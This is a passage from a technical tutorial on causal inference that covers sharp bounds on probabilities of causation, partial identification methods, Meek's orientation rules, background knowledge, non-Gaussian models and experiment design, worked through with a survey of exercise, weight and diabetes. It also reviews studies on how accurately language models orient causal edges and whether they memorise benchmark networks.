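Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, derived sharp bounds for it. If r₀ is the risk of diabetes if nobody exercised and r₁ is the risk if everyone did, the PNS is at least the largest of

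- 0
- r₀ − r₁
- r₀ − P(Y=1)
- P(Y=1) − r₁

and at most the smallest of

- r₀
- 1 − r₁
- P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1)
- r₀ − r₁ + P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0).

The two most useful terms are r₀ − r₁ and r₀. The share of "prevented" is at least r₀ − r₁, because that difference equals the share of "prevented" minus the share of "caused". It is at most r₀, because everyone in "prevented" would have diabetes without exercise.

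We can get r₀ and r₁ from a trial or, if there are no hidden common causes, from the survey and the completed DAG. In the survey, 30 per cent of people have diabetes.

| Term | If weight affects exercise (Z→X) | If exercise affects weight (X→Z) |
|---|---|---|
| r₀ − r₁ | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.44 − 0.16 = 0.28 |
| r₀ − P(Y=1) | 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 | 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14 |
| P(Y=1) − r₁ | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
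| **Lower bound** | **0.10** | **0.28** |
| r₀ | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 1 − r₁ | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1) | 0.42 + 0.22 = 0.64 | 0.42 + 0.22 = 0.64 |
| r₀ − r₁ + P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0) | 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.46 | 0.28 + 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.64 |
| **Upper bound** | **0.35** | **0.44** |

So exercise makes the difference for between 10 and 35 per cent of people if weight affects exercise, and for between 28 and 44 per cent if exercise affects weight. If we knew neither r₀ nor r₁, we could use only the terms 0 and 0.64, so the interval would be [0, 0.64].

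Tian and Pearl also bound the probability of necessity, which concerns people who had both the exposure and the outcome. If the exposure is not exercising, this is the share of non-exercisers with diabetes who would have avoided diabetes by exercising. Its lower bound is (P(Y=1) − r₁) / P(X=0, Y=1), or zero if that is negative. For the survey, this gives 0.05 / 0.22, or about 23 per cent, if weight affects exercise, and 0.14 / 0.22, or about 64 per cent, if exercise affects weight. The upper bound is 100 per cent in both cases.

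### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that exercise never causes diabetes in anyone. If we accept it, the share of "caused" is zero and the share of "prevented" equals r₀ − r₁, so each interval reduces to its lower end.

| | If weight affects exercise | If exercise affects weight | If the direction is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monotonicity | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
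| With monotonicity | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 or 0.28 |

To get a single answer, we need to know the direction of the edge and assume monotonicity. If we know only the direction, we still get an interval, because even in a trial we never observe the same person's outcomes both with and without exercise. Assuming monotonicity without knowing the direction leaves two possible values, because we still do not know r₀ and r₁.

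Monotonicity also helps little if we allow hidden common causes without restriction. It only cuts the interval for the total effect from [−0.64, 0.36] to [−0.64, 0]. The new upper bound comes entirely from assuming that exercise does no harm on average, and we still can't tell from the data whether it does any good.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If exercise never causes diabetes, then r₁ ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ r₀, so a trial that violated either inequality would show that the assumption is false. Both inequalities hold in the survey whichever way the edge points. But they would also hold if each person's outcomes with and without exercise were drawn independently, and then exercise would cause diabetes in some people. The case for monotonicity therefore has to come from knowledge of how exercise works.

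### Narrowing the interval with other variables

Another way to narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds is to use more of the data. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) calculates the bounds separately for groups of people and then combines them. Suppose a trial found that a drug raised the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in women and lowered it by 20 points in men, with equal numbers of each. The average effect and Tian and Pearl's lower bound for the whole population would both be zero. But at least 20 per cent of the women would recover only with the drug, so combining the groups gives a lower bound of 10 per cent for everyone.

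This doesn't help in the survey, because exercise lowers the risk by the same amount with and without a family history. If weight affects exercise, the interval is [0.10, 0.30] for people without a family history and [0.10, 0.40] for people with one. Averaging the endpoints gives [0.10, 0.35] again. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes that averaged bounds are sharp exactly when the bounds within the groups are uniformly sharp, so averaging does not always give the narrowest possible interval.

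*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) extends the approach to cases where we know only part of the graph. The basic method needs variables that the treatment does not affect. The data on these variables can come from separate tables, such as one with age and another with smoking. A linear program combines the tables, which can give narrower bounds than using each one separately.

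They can also use a mediator if the other variables block every back-door path. This adds the condition that, given the value the mediator would take under the treatment, the value it would take under another treatment gives no further information about the outcome. The condition involves products of unknown shares, which makes the program nonlinear. In their simulations, both methods consistently improved on Tian and Pearl's bounds.

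When a treatment has more than two levels, such as several doses, we may want the probability that each dose would lead to its own specified outcome. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that earlier formulas for such questions give sharp bounds, so we do not need to run an optimisation for each question.

### Bounds from a PAG

After learning a PAG from data, we could in principle calculate bounds for every graph it represents and report the lowest and highest values. Bellot's 2023 paper shows that we can ignore many of these graphs. For example, if we can add a two-headed arrow to a graph without removing an independence, we can ignore the original graph because the new one allows every model the original does. Even so, Bellot concludes that the approach is impractical beyond a handful of variables.

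Bellot's alternative, Partial IDP, takes only the PAG and the distribution of the data. It works like the IDP algorithm, but where IDP would fail, it bounds the missing term using a larger term it can calculate. It then combines the pieces, dividing by an upper bound to get a lower bound for the whole, and by a lower bound to get an upper bound.

For example, suppose a query sets three variables, A, B and C, and IDP can deal with A and B but not with a possible hidden common cause of C and the outcome. In a case of this kind that Bellot works through, the bounds are

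P(c) P(y | a, c) ≤ P(y | do(a, b, c)) ≤ P(c) P(y | a, c) + 1 − P(c).

If half the population has C = c, the interval is 0.5 wide. The natural bounds use only people who have all three values, so if these people make up a tenth of the population, the natural bounds are 0.9 wide.

In the diabetes survey, the PAG does not narrow the bounds on the effect of exercise, which remain [−0.64, 0.36]. It allows a hidden common cause of exercise and diabetes strong enough to produce either extreme.

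Bellot also applied the method to data on signalling proteins in cells, to bound the probability that RAF, MEK and ERK would all show low activity after an intervention that inactivates PKC. The bounds were 0.021 and 0.086. For high activity in all three, they were 0.112 and 0.312. The network that biologists generally accept gives single estimates of 0.044 and 0.186, which lie inside these intervals. The intervals do not allow for sampling error, either in the data or in the learned PAG.

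Partial IDP is sound, so its bounds contain the true effect if the PAG and the distribution are correct. But the bounds are not known to be sharp in general, so a wide interval may be partly due to the method rather than a lack of information.

### Bounds from a causal order alone

*Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, August 2026) presents a method that needs even less information. It takes only the data and the query, with no graph. Its only causal assumption is the order implied by the query. For example, a query about the effect of exercise on diabetes makes sense only if exercise comes before diabetes. Any variable may affect any later one, and hidden common causes may link all of them.

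The method writes the query as a linear program over response types, then merges types that are indistinguishable in both the data and the query. It handles counterfactual queries, including nested ones, and can use experimental results. Rossetto and Antonucci prove that the bounds are sharp by constructing models that attain them.

They also prove that if the query leaves part of the order open, every order consistent with the query gives the same bounds. This is useful for partly directed graphs. For instance, the bounds on the effect of setting both exercise and weight do not depend on which of the two comes first. Variables outside the query make no difference either, so the method again gives [−0.64, 0.36] for the effect of exercise alone.

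The bounds are wide because the method ignores independences and missing arrows. Rossetto and Antonucci compared their bounds for two trials with imperfect compliance with those that Balke and Pearl obtained from a graph. The graph assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden cause with the outcome.

| Trial | Effect, using the graph | Effect, using the order alone |
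|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | −0.195 to 0.005 | −0.587 to 0.412 |
| Coronary disease prevention | 0.262 to 0.868 | −0.685 to 0.971 |

In the second trial, the sign of the effect is known only if we accept the graph.

Rossetto and Antonucci also reanalysed well-known data on admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. They bounded the natural direct effect of an applicant's gender on admission, with choice of department as the mediator. With the order alone, the effect could be anywhere from −0.691 to 0.688. A standard model with stronger assumptions gives 0.043, which looks like evidence of little discrimination but depends almost entirely on those assumptions. This query had 294,912 combinations of response types, which the method merged into 60 groups.

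### When one linear program is enough

If we do have a graph, we can use the test in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, November 2026) to check in advance whether we can avoid the slower polynomial methods. "Linear" refers to the linear program. The relationships between the variables can take any form, but each variable must have a finite number of values.

The input is a known causal graph, a query and a table of data in which every combination of values occurs. As in the ID algorithm, the test divides the graph into components linked by hidden common causes, and each component may contain at most two such causes. One linear program then gives sharp bounds for every such table exactly when three conditions hold:

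- The components that the query does not use can reproduce any data that satisfy the independences the test checks.
- Each component that the query does use has at most one hidden common cause, or has two and one of them reaches every variable in the component that has a parent.
- The query does not multiply unknown shares from different components.

An example of Bellot's shows how a graph can narrow the bounds. X affects Y only through W, and a hidden variable affects X and W but not Y. Half the population has X = 1, and 35 per cent has both X = 1 and W = 1. The probability of Y is 0.6 when W = 1 and 0.4 when W = 0. If we set X to 1 for everyone, the natural bounds imply that between 35 and 85 per cent of people would have W = 1. The probability of Y would therefore be between 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.47 and 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.57. If the hidden variable might also affect Y, the interval would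 be [0.27, 0.77].

Many counterfactual queries fail the third condition. In the diabetes survey, if weight affects exercise, the PNS depends only on how diabetes responds to exercise, and one linear program is enough. If exercise affects weight, the PNS also depends on how weight responds to exercise. The shares for weight and diabetes then multiply, so the query fails the test. Tian and Pearl's bounds are still sharp for the survey's numbers, but the linear program does not guarantee this for every table.

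Bellot's software, partialid, applies the test and chooses a solver. Bellot compared it with Autobounds, the software of Duarte and co-authors, on small problems that pass the test. Both programs ran on a laptop and gave the same intervals.

| Problem | Bounds | partialid | Autobounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and outcome with a hidden common cause | 0.350 to 0.850 | under 1 ms | 0.6 s |
| Trial with imperfect compliance | 0.283 to 0.615 | 14 ms | 0.5 s |
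| Front-door graph | 0.650 | 1 ms | 5.5 s |
| X→W→Y, as described above | 0.470 to 0.570 | 1 ms | 25 s |

Autobounds also handles problems that fail the test. For some of these, partialid returns a valid interval that may be too wide, and labels it as such.

The program often stays linear when further assumptions are added. The first row of the table comes from an example about job training, where the query is the share of people who would have a job if everyone received training. Assuming that training never prevents anyone from having a job raises the lower bound from 0.350 to 0.550. Assuming instead that hidden causes can change the odds of training by at most a factor of three narrows the interval to [0.467, 0.800].

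Bellot and Dhir (August 2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, train a neural network on data from many randomly generated causal models. The network then estimates the range of possible answers from a new table, without solving a new program for each problem. The estimate is approximate, whereas a linear program that passes Bellot's test gives the exact bounds.

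## Fixing arrow directions with background knowledge and modelling assumptions

To turn a list or an interval into a single answer, we have to add information, some of which requires no new data. We may know that one event came before another, or be willing to assume something about the functions that generate the data. In the survey, the CPDAG leaves only X—Z, the edge between exercise and weight, undirected. In larger graphs, one known direction often determines several others.

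### How one arrow directs others

Suppose a graph contains the chain A—B—C, where A and C are not adjacent, and we learn that A affects B. Then B must affect C, because the alternative, A→B←C, is an unshielded collider, which we would have detected from the data. This one fact therefore directs both edges. If we instead learn that B affects A, the edge between B and C can still point either way.

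This is the first of Meek's four rules for directing edges. In each small graph below, the rule turns A—B into A→B.

| Rule | What the graph contains | Why B→A is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C→A—B, with C and B not adjacent | It would create a new unshielded collider, C→A←B. |
| 2 | A→C→B and A—B | It would complete a cycle. |
| 3 | A—B, A—C→B and A—D→B, with C and D not adjacent | C→A and D→A would have to follow to avoid cycles, and they would form a new unshielded collider. |
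| 4 | A—B, A—C, A—D and D→C→B, with B and D not adjacent | C→A and then D→A would have to follow to avoid cycles, and D→A←B would be a new unshielded collider. |

The first three rules find every arrow in a CPDAG, and we need the fourth only after adding outside knowledge. Meek proves that if an edge is still undirected when no rule applies, it points one way in some DAG that fits the knowledge and the other way in another. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) notes that repeating the rules always leads to the same final graph, whatever order we apply them in.

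Meek writes background knowledge as a list of required arrows and a list of forbidden arrows. If one direction of an edge is forbidden, the edge must point the other way. The procedure fails if a required arrow joins two variables that are not adjacent, or if an entry contradicts an arrow already in the graph. In either case, no DAG fits both the independences and the background knowledge, so at least one of the two is wrong.

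### Time order and tiers

The most common way to direct arrows is to use time order. In a study that follows people for years, we can sort the variables into tiers, such as birth, childhood and adulthood, and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. If the data show that two variables in different tiers are adjacent, and there are no hidden common causes, the arrow between them must point to the later variable. The tiers alone do not show that any earlier variable causes a later one.

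*Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) proves that tiers are easier to work with than other background knowledge. After we direct the edges between tiers of a CPDAG, we can find all the other edge directions that follow using rule 1 alone. Local IDA can fail when we add single arrows to a CPDAG, but it remains valid if all the added knowledge comes from tiers.

They also show that knowledge about early variables usually helps most, because rule 1 carries directions forward. In one of their examples, the CPDAG directs two of seven edges, and adding three tiers raises this to six. Merging the last two tiers still directs six, and splitting the variables into five tiers directs no more. A four-tier ordering that puts one more variable in the first tier does worse, because it leaves an early edge undirected. In simulations with 6,000 random DAGs of 25 variables, early knowledge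 also directed more edges than equally detailed late knowledge.

In a simplified cohort study, the first wave recorded the mother's age, smoking during pregnancy, the length of the pregnancy and birth weight, and the second wave recorded the child's health. Knowing which wave came first directs only two more edges. Placing the mother's age before smoking, and smoking before everything else, directs the whole graph. Experts may disagree about whether the length of the pregnancy comes before birth weight, but that makes no difference here.

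We can also use tiers while learning the graph. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) reports that this reduces errors and conflicts in finite samples.

### Known causes and known non-causes

If we know that one variable directly causes another, we can draw an arrow from the first to the second. Knowing that X does not cause T, even indirectly, can give us several arrows. On every possibly causal path from X to T that has no shortcuts, the first edge must point into X. If it pointed out of X, rule 1 would direct the rest of the path towards T, and X would cause T.

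Knowing that X causes Y by some unknown route is harder to use, but it is sometimes enough to direct every edge in the graph. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Representation of Pairwise Causal Background Knowledge*, give the example of the undirected chain smoking—bronchitis—dyspnea (shortness of breath). Three DAGs fit the chain, but smoking causes dyspnea in only one.

In other cases a graph cannot represent all the information. Suppose undirected edges join X, A and B to one another and join A and B to Y, and we know that X causes Y. Then A→Y and B→Y follow, and X must directly cause A or B. An MPDAG cannot express this "or". The MPDAG with A→Y and B→Y represents six DAGs, but X causes Y in only four of them.

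Fang and colleagues therefore split the knowledge into an MPDAG and a short list of leftover "or" statements. They prove that whether an effect is identified depends only on the MPDAG, so Perković's criterion still applies. The leftover statements matter only when we list the possible effects, because they can rule out some values. Fang and colleagues also give fast methods for checking whether pieces of knowledge contradict one another.

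All these results assume no hidden common causes. *Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (Venkateswaran and Perković, 2024) extends the approach to graphs that allow them, but we can then conclude less from the same fact. Knowing that weight came before exercise adds an arrowhead at exercise in the survey's PAG, changing X ∘–∘ Z to Z ∘→ X. A hidden variable could still account for the association between weight and exercise, and the effect of exercise on diabetes remains unidentified.

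### When did the survey record weight?

Suppose a nurse weighed everyone in January, and the question about exercise covered February to December. Exercise in those months cannot have affected a weight recorded before them, so the edge must be Z→X, and the total effect of exercise is −0.10.

The fact is about two measurements, but weight and exercise both go on for years. January weight may partly reflect exercise in earlier years, and people who exercised then are more likely to exercise now, so past exercise may be a hidden common cause of January weight and present exercise. Adjusting for January weight still gives the right answer if past exercise affects diabetes only through that weight and present exercise. If past exercise has any other lasting benefit, −0.10 is wrong.

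The problem is worse if the nurse weighed people in December and an analyst reasons that people's weight was mostly settled before the year began. Suppose half the population was overweight in January, and 25 per cent of them exercised during the year, compared with 75 per cent of everyone else. The share who were overweight in December was:

| | Exercised | Did not exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight in January | 50% | 90% |
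| Not overweight in January | 10% | 50% |

If diabetes depends on December weight, exercise and family history as before, this model reproduces the survey's table exactly. For example, the proportion of those who exercised who were overweight in December is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If everyone had exercised, 30 per cent would have been overweight in December and the risk of diabetes would have been 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. If nobody had exercised, 70 per cent would have been overweight and the risk would have been 0.41. The effect of exercise is −0.22, rather than −0.10 or −0.28, because January weight is now a hidden common cause of exercise and December weight.

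Recording both weights solves this. They become separate variables in separate tiers, and we adjust for January weight and leave December weight alone.

### Linear models with non-normal noise

We can also find arrow directions by assuming something about the functions. In the simplest case, there are two variables, with Y = bX + E and the noise E independent of X. We can regress each variable on the other and look at the residuals, the parts of one variable that the other does not predict.

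Let X and E be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let b = 1. The regression of Y on X has slope 1, and the regression of X on Y has slope 0.5.

| X | E | Y | Residual of Y given X (Y − X) | Residual of X given Y (X − 0.5Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the causal direction, the residual is E, which is independent of X. In the reverse direction, the residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. The residual is zero when Y is 2 or −2 and nonzero when Y is 0.

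Ni gives the general calculation. If X and E have mean zero and variances v_X and v_E, the reverse regression has slope

a = b v_X / (b² v_X + v_E),

and its residual is

X − aY = (1 − ab)X − aE.

Both Y and this residual are linear combinations of X and E. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such combinations can be independent only if X and E are both normally distributed. Otherwise, the residual is independent of the predictor only when the regression runs in the causal direction.

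If X and E are both normal, the method fails. A least-squares residual is always uncorrelated with the predictor, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The residual is therefore independent of the predictor in both directions, and nothing else in the data distinguishes the two directions.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) extends the idea to any number of variables. One version looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals when we regress the others on it, and places it first in the causal order. It then removes that variable's contribution from the others and repeats the search. Hidden common causes and measurement error undermine the argument because they add further sources to the mixtures. If the noise is close to normal, even a large sample may give little information about direction.

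### Other assumptions about the functions

Additive-noise models replace the straight line with a curve, Y = f(X) + E, and can often determine the direction even if the noise is normal. For example, let Y = X² plus a little noise, with X symmetric around zero. X is near 0 when Y is near 0, but near either 2 or −2 when Y is near 4, so the spread of the errors will depend on Y whatever function of Y we use to predict X.

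We choose the direction by checking whether the residuals are independent, not by which regression predicts better, because a reverse regression can predict well and still leave dependent residuals. A poorly fitted curve can also leave dependent residuals in the correct direction, so we also need to check the fit. We don't have to direct every edge this way. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) describes turning a CPDAG into a DAG by directing one edge at a time and applying Meek's rules after each step.

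We can also fix the arrow directions by assuming that every variable in a linear model has noise of the same variance, σ². This works even when the noise is normal. In the chain X→Y→W with nonzero coefficients b and c, the variances are σ² for X, (1 + b²)σ² for Y and (1 + c² + b²c²)σ² for W. X must come first because it has the smallest variance. After removing X's contribution from Y and W, we can place Y before W in the same way.

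The weakness of this assumption is that variance depends on units. Recording weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its noise variance by a million without changing what causes what. The assumption is plausible for repeated readings from one kind of instrument, but it means little when the variables are hours of exercise and kilograms of body weight.

For counts, such as visits to a doctor, we can compare the variance with the mean. If each count follows a Poisson distribution given its causes, the variance equals the mean for a count with no causes in the graph and exceeds it for a count whose causes vary. Ni warns that a hidden common cause or a wrong choice of distribution also inflates the variance.

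These methods don't help with the survey as it stands, because its variables are yes-or-no answers and both directions of X—Z reproduce the table perfectly. Ni notes that some restrictions that work with several categories are uninformative with only two. The methods could be applied to a survey that recorded hours of exercise and kilograms of weight, but the answer would depend on the assumed form of the functions.

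### Comparing different settings

Comparing places or periods in which only one mechanism differs can also reveal an arrow's direction. Suppose a second town subsidises gyms, 70 per cent of its people exercise, and it otherwise resembles the first. If weight affects exercise, the subsidy changes how likely people of each weight are to exercise, but not how many people are overweight. If exercise affects weight, the subsidy leads to fewer people being overweight, but the share who are overweight among those who exercise stays the same.

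| | First town | Second town, if weight affects exercise | Second town, if exercise affects weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who exercise | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Share who are overweight | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Share who are overweight among those who exercise | 20% | 36% | 20% |

(The second column assumes that 50 per cent of overweight people and 90 per cent of everyone else exercise in the second town.)

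This is the same idea as adding the gym variable to the survey. The town becomes a variable in the first tier, connected to weight only through exercise, and we then direct X—Z with ordinary independence tests. Rabel and Runge cite several methods that combine data from different settings, and they note that such data are especially useful for directing edges.

The method can fail if the towns differ in more than the subsidy. If the second town also has healthier food, its share of overweight people could be lower whichever way the edge points. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to the subsidy would then choose the wrong direction if weight affects exercise.

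### Knowing only what the treatment directly affects

Sometimes a little knowledge about the treatment can replace the rest of the graph. Shah and colleagues consider a treatment and an outcome with a hidden common cause, as with smoking and cancer. They assume that the treatment affects the outcome and that we know and have measured everything the treatment directly affects. The data then have to pass three tests. Some set of other measured variables, S, must make the treatment's direct effects independent of the outcome, given the treatment and S. S must also split into two parts:

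- The first part is independent of the treatment.
- The second part is independent of the treatment given its direct effects and the first part.

If S passes, the front-door formula is correct with S in place of the mediator, and we don't need to know any other arrows. The first test alone shows that the effect is identified, but not which formula to use.

In the smoking example, suppose tar is the only direct effect of smoking and we also measure cell damage, which tar causes and which leads to cancer. Then tar is independent of cancer given smoking and cell damage, and cell damage is independent of smoking given tar. Cell damage therefore meets the conditions for S, with the first part of S empty, so we can apply the front-door formula to it even though no PAG identifies the effect.

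However, the three tests cannot check the central assumption that tar is the only direct effect of smoking, so support for it has to come from biology. If smoking also caused cancer directly, tar would still be independent of cancer given smoking and cell damage, and cell damage would still be independent of smoking given tar. The data would pass all three tests, but the formula would be wrong.

### Asking a language model

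Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried asking large language models which way an arrow points. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026), the most favourable recent test, used 26 published networks with disguised variable names. In Asia, a well-known network about lung disease, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel", for example. Three small commercial language models proposed edges, and three learning algorithms did the same from data.

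| | Language models | Learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| True edges found | 60% | 80% |
| Correct direction, among the true edges found | 96% | 77% |

Combining the two corrected 210 of the 312 arrows that the algorithms had got wrong or left uncertain. But the 96 per cent covers only the edges that the models proposed, which were probably the more obvious ones. The disguises may also have revealed something about the original networks, because another language model had seen those networks before it wrote the disguises and the variable descriptions.

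Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, report a much less favourable result. They asked 12 open-weight models whether A directly causes B, for every ordered pair of variables in six networks. When the true arrow ran from B to A, the answer was yes 36 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for pairs with no direct or indirect link from A to B and no arrow from B to A. In about 85 per cent of these reversed cases, the reported confidence was at least 80 per cent.

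The different questions probably explain part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues asked about each direction separately, so a model could answer yes to both, whereas Kitson and Constantinou's models gave one overall direction for each edge. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version with three possible answers and found that separate questions did not account for all the errors. To direct an edge already found in the data, it seems best to ask the model to choose between the two directions or answer "cannot tell". A model's stated confidence deserves little weight. Agreement between models and between differently worded questions was a somewhat better guide, although the improvement was not statistically significant.

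A model may also do well because it has memorised the test. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of causes and effects, does not show that a model can infer causation. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation by giving a model only the name of a network and its variables. The model reproduced every edge of Asia and two other small standard networks, but none of the edges in four networks that experts had published more recently.

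Accuracy fell on the newer networks too. Srivastava and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. A language model scored 0.93 on Asia but only 0.54 on a network of similar size about Alzheimer's disease. The score on the Alzheimer's network rose to 0.67 when a learning algorithm used the model's answers as a starting point.

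Later checks suggest that memorisation is mostly a problem with the best-known networks. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that the model gpt-5-nano could reproduce Asia almost perfectly but little or nothing of four other networks. Kumar and colleagues flagged five of 72 combinations of model and network, all involving a version of Asia. *DMCD* (2026) found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results. To avoid this problem, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) builds random test graphs from a database of causal relations.

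So language models do seem to contain some information about causal directions in well-studied subjects, and newer or larger models than these may contain more. But general knowledge can't settle the edge between exercise and weight, because both directions are well documented and the right one for the survey depends on when the nurse weighed people. A model can help only if we describe to it how the survey worked, and then the direction really comes from the survey's timetable.

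### How an error spreads

Meek's rules infer further arrows from a false arrow just as they do from a true one. Suppose the truth is a chain of ten variables, A₁₀→A₉→…→A₁, and the data leave all nine edges undirected. If someone wrongly enters A₁→A₂, rule 1 directs the other eight edges the wrong way as well. If someone wrongly enters A₉→A₁₀ instead, the rules direct no other edges, so only that arrow is wrong. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) proves in general that Meek's rules only "propagate downstream". An entered arrow with many undirected edges downstream of it can therefore do the most good if it is right, but also the most harm if it is wrong.

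Even when accuracy on single edges is high, errors can be likely across many edges. If each answer is right 96 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

Contradictions reveal some errors. If the CPDAG is right, an expert who answers both A→B and C→B on the chain A—B—C must be wrong about at least one of them. *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (2023) uses such inconsistencies to estimate which answers are most likely to be wrong. It then compares two ways of choosing the next edge to direct: picking the edge that leaves the fewest DAGs, or picking the edge with the lowest risk of excluding the true DAG. The second is safer because it accounts for every arrow that would follow by Meek's rules.

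*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) builds the check into the rules by rejecting any proposed arrow that would create a cycle and using rule 1 only if the result agrees with the independences recorded from the data.

### Recording the knowledge

Readers can't dispute a fact they can't find, and a finished graph does not show which arrows came from data and which from someone's opinion. It helps to keep each added fact in a separate record, apart from the arrows that follow from it. For the survey, the record might look like this:

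| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Exercise did not affect recorded weight |
| Kind of knowledge | Time order |
| Basis | A nurse weighed everyone in January; the exercise question covers February to December |
| What would undermine it | A later weighing; past exercise with a lasting effect on diabetes |
| Arrow added directly | Z→X |
| Arrows added by Meek's rules | None |
| Effect of exercise with the fact | −0.10 |
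| Effect without it | −0.10 or −0.28 |

When we have several facts, we can remove each one in turn, apply the rules again and see whether the answer changes. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* builds this check into its method by treating each candidate edge as an assumption that other evidence can overturn.

When experts disagree about the order of two variables, Bang and Didelez suggest putting both in the same tier. The resulting graph may have more undirected edges, but it contains only arrows that both sides accept.

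## Choosing experiments that settle the question

If neither the timetable of a study nor a believable assumption settles the direction of an edge, we can run an experiment. The obvious choice is a trial that tests the treatment and records the outcome, but it may take too long, cost too much or be unethical. Other experiments can direct edges, replace a trial that nobody can run, or narrow the bounds on the answer.

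### Randomising a variable to direct its edges

Suppose we assign exercise at random to people like those in the survey and weigh them afterwards. If exercise affects weight, 20 per cent of those who exercise will be overweight, compared with 80 per cent of those who don't. If weight affects exercise, our assignment overrides that influence, and 50 per cent of each group will be overweight.

If we also recorded who developed diabetes, the same trial would measure the total effect directly, and we would not need the graph. But diabetes takes years to develop, while weight changes within months, so it is faster to use the trial only to direct the edge and then estimate the effect from the survey. A trial that measures only weight also needs far fewer people. With 20 people in each group, a difference of 0.6 in the share who are overweight is almost four standard errors from zero. To distinguish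 an effect on diabetes of −0.10 from one of −0.28 equally clearly, we would need about 180 people in each group.

It may also be easier to randomise the other end of the edge. In a trial of a weight-loss drug, people who took the drug would exercise more if weight affects exercise, and no more than before if exercise affects weight. We would then know the effect of exercise without assigning exercise to anyone, provided that the drug does not change people's energy or mood except through weight. Knowing the direction would also settle the effect of being overweight in the survey, and it can be used for any other query that depends on it.

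*Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) proves that an experiment on one variable reveals the direction of every edge at that variable, if the CPDAG is correct and there are no hidden common causes. Meek's rules may then direct other edges. The result covers both hard and soft interventions. A hard intervention overrides a variable's usual causes, as when an experimenter decides how much alcohol a volunteer drinks. A soft intervention only adds a new influence, as the weight-loss drug does. Sometimes only a soft intervention is feasible. For example, an experimenter can influence a volunteer's blood pressure but can't set it to a chosen value.

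If hidden common causes are possible, we learn less from the trial of exercise. If weight does not respond, the reason could be that weight affects exercise or that a hidden variable affects both, so we would have to randomise weight as well to find out which. Even if we knew the direction, a hidden common cause of exercise and diabetes could prevent us from identifying the effect from the survey. This makes the case for recording diabetes in the trial much stronger.

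### How many experiments a whole graph needs

If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to direct every edge among N variables, a result that Ghassami and colleagues credit to Frederick Eberhardt and co-authors. Some graphs need all N − 1. Suppose undirected edges join every pair of variables, and each variable we randomise turns out to affect all those we have not yet randomised. We then learn nothing about the order of the rest and must continue until only one remains, even if we use the previous results to choose each experiment.

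Randomising several variables at once sharply reduces the number of experiments needed. Any experiment that randomises exactly one end of an edge reveals its direction. If we randomise both ends, we override the influence in both directions and learn nothing about that edge. We can number the variables in binary, then randomise those whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every edge, at least one experiment randomises exactly one end. Eight variables then need three experiments instead of seven, and 1,000 variables need ten instead of 999. But each experiment has to control about half the variables, which few studies of people could manage.

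Many graphs need far fewer experiments than the worst case, even when each experiment randomises only one variable. For example, the undirected chain of ten variables, A₁—A₂—…—A₁₀, from the discussion of how errors spread, represents ten DAGs, one for each variable that could be the first cause, from which all the arrows lead away. Randomising a variable splits the rest of the chain into pieces. Unless that variable is the first cause, the experiment shows which piece contains the first cause, and only the edges inside that piece remain undirected.

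| Variable randomised | Edges directed in the worst case | Edges directed on average |
|---|---|---|
| A₁₀, at the end | 1 of 9 | 1.8 of 9 |
| A₅, near the middle | 5 of 9 | 5.8 of 9 |

Ghassami and colleagues use both the average and the worst case. Only the average assumes that all ten DAGs are equally likely, which is as doubtful here as it is when we count the entries in a list of possible effects.

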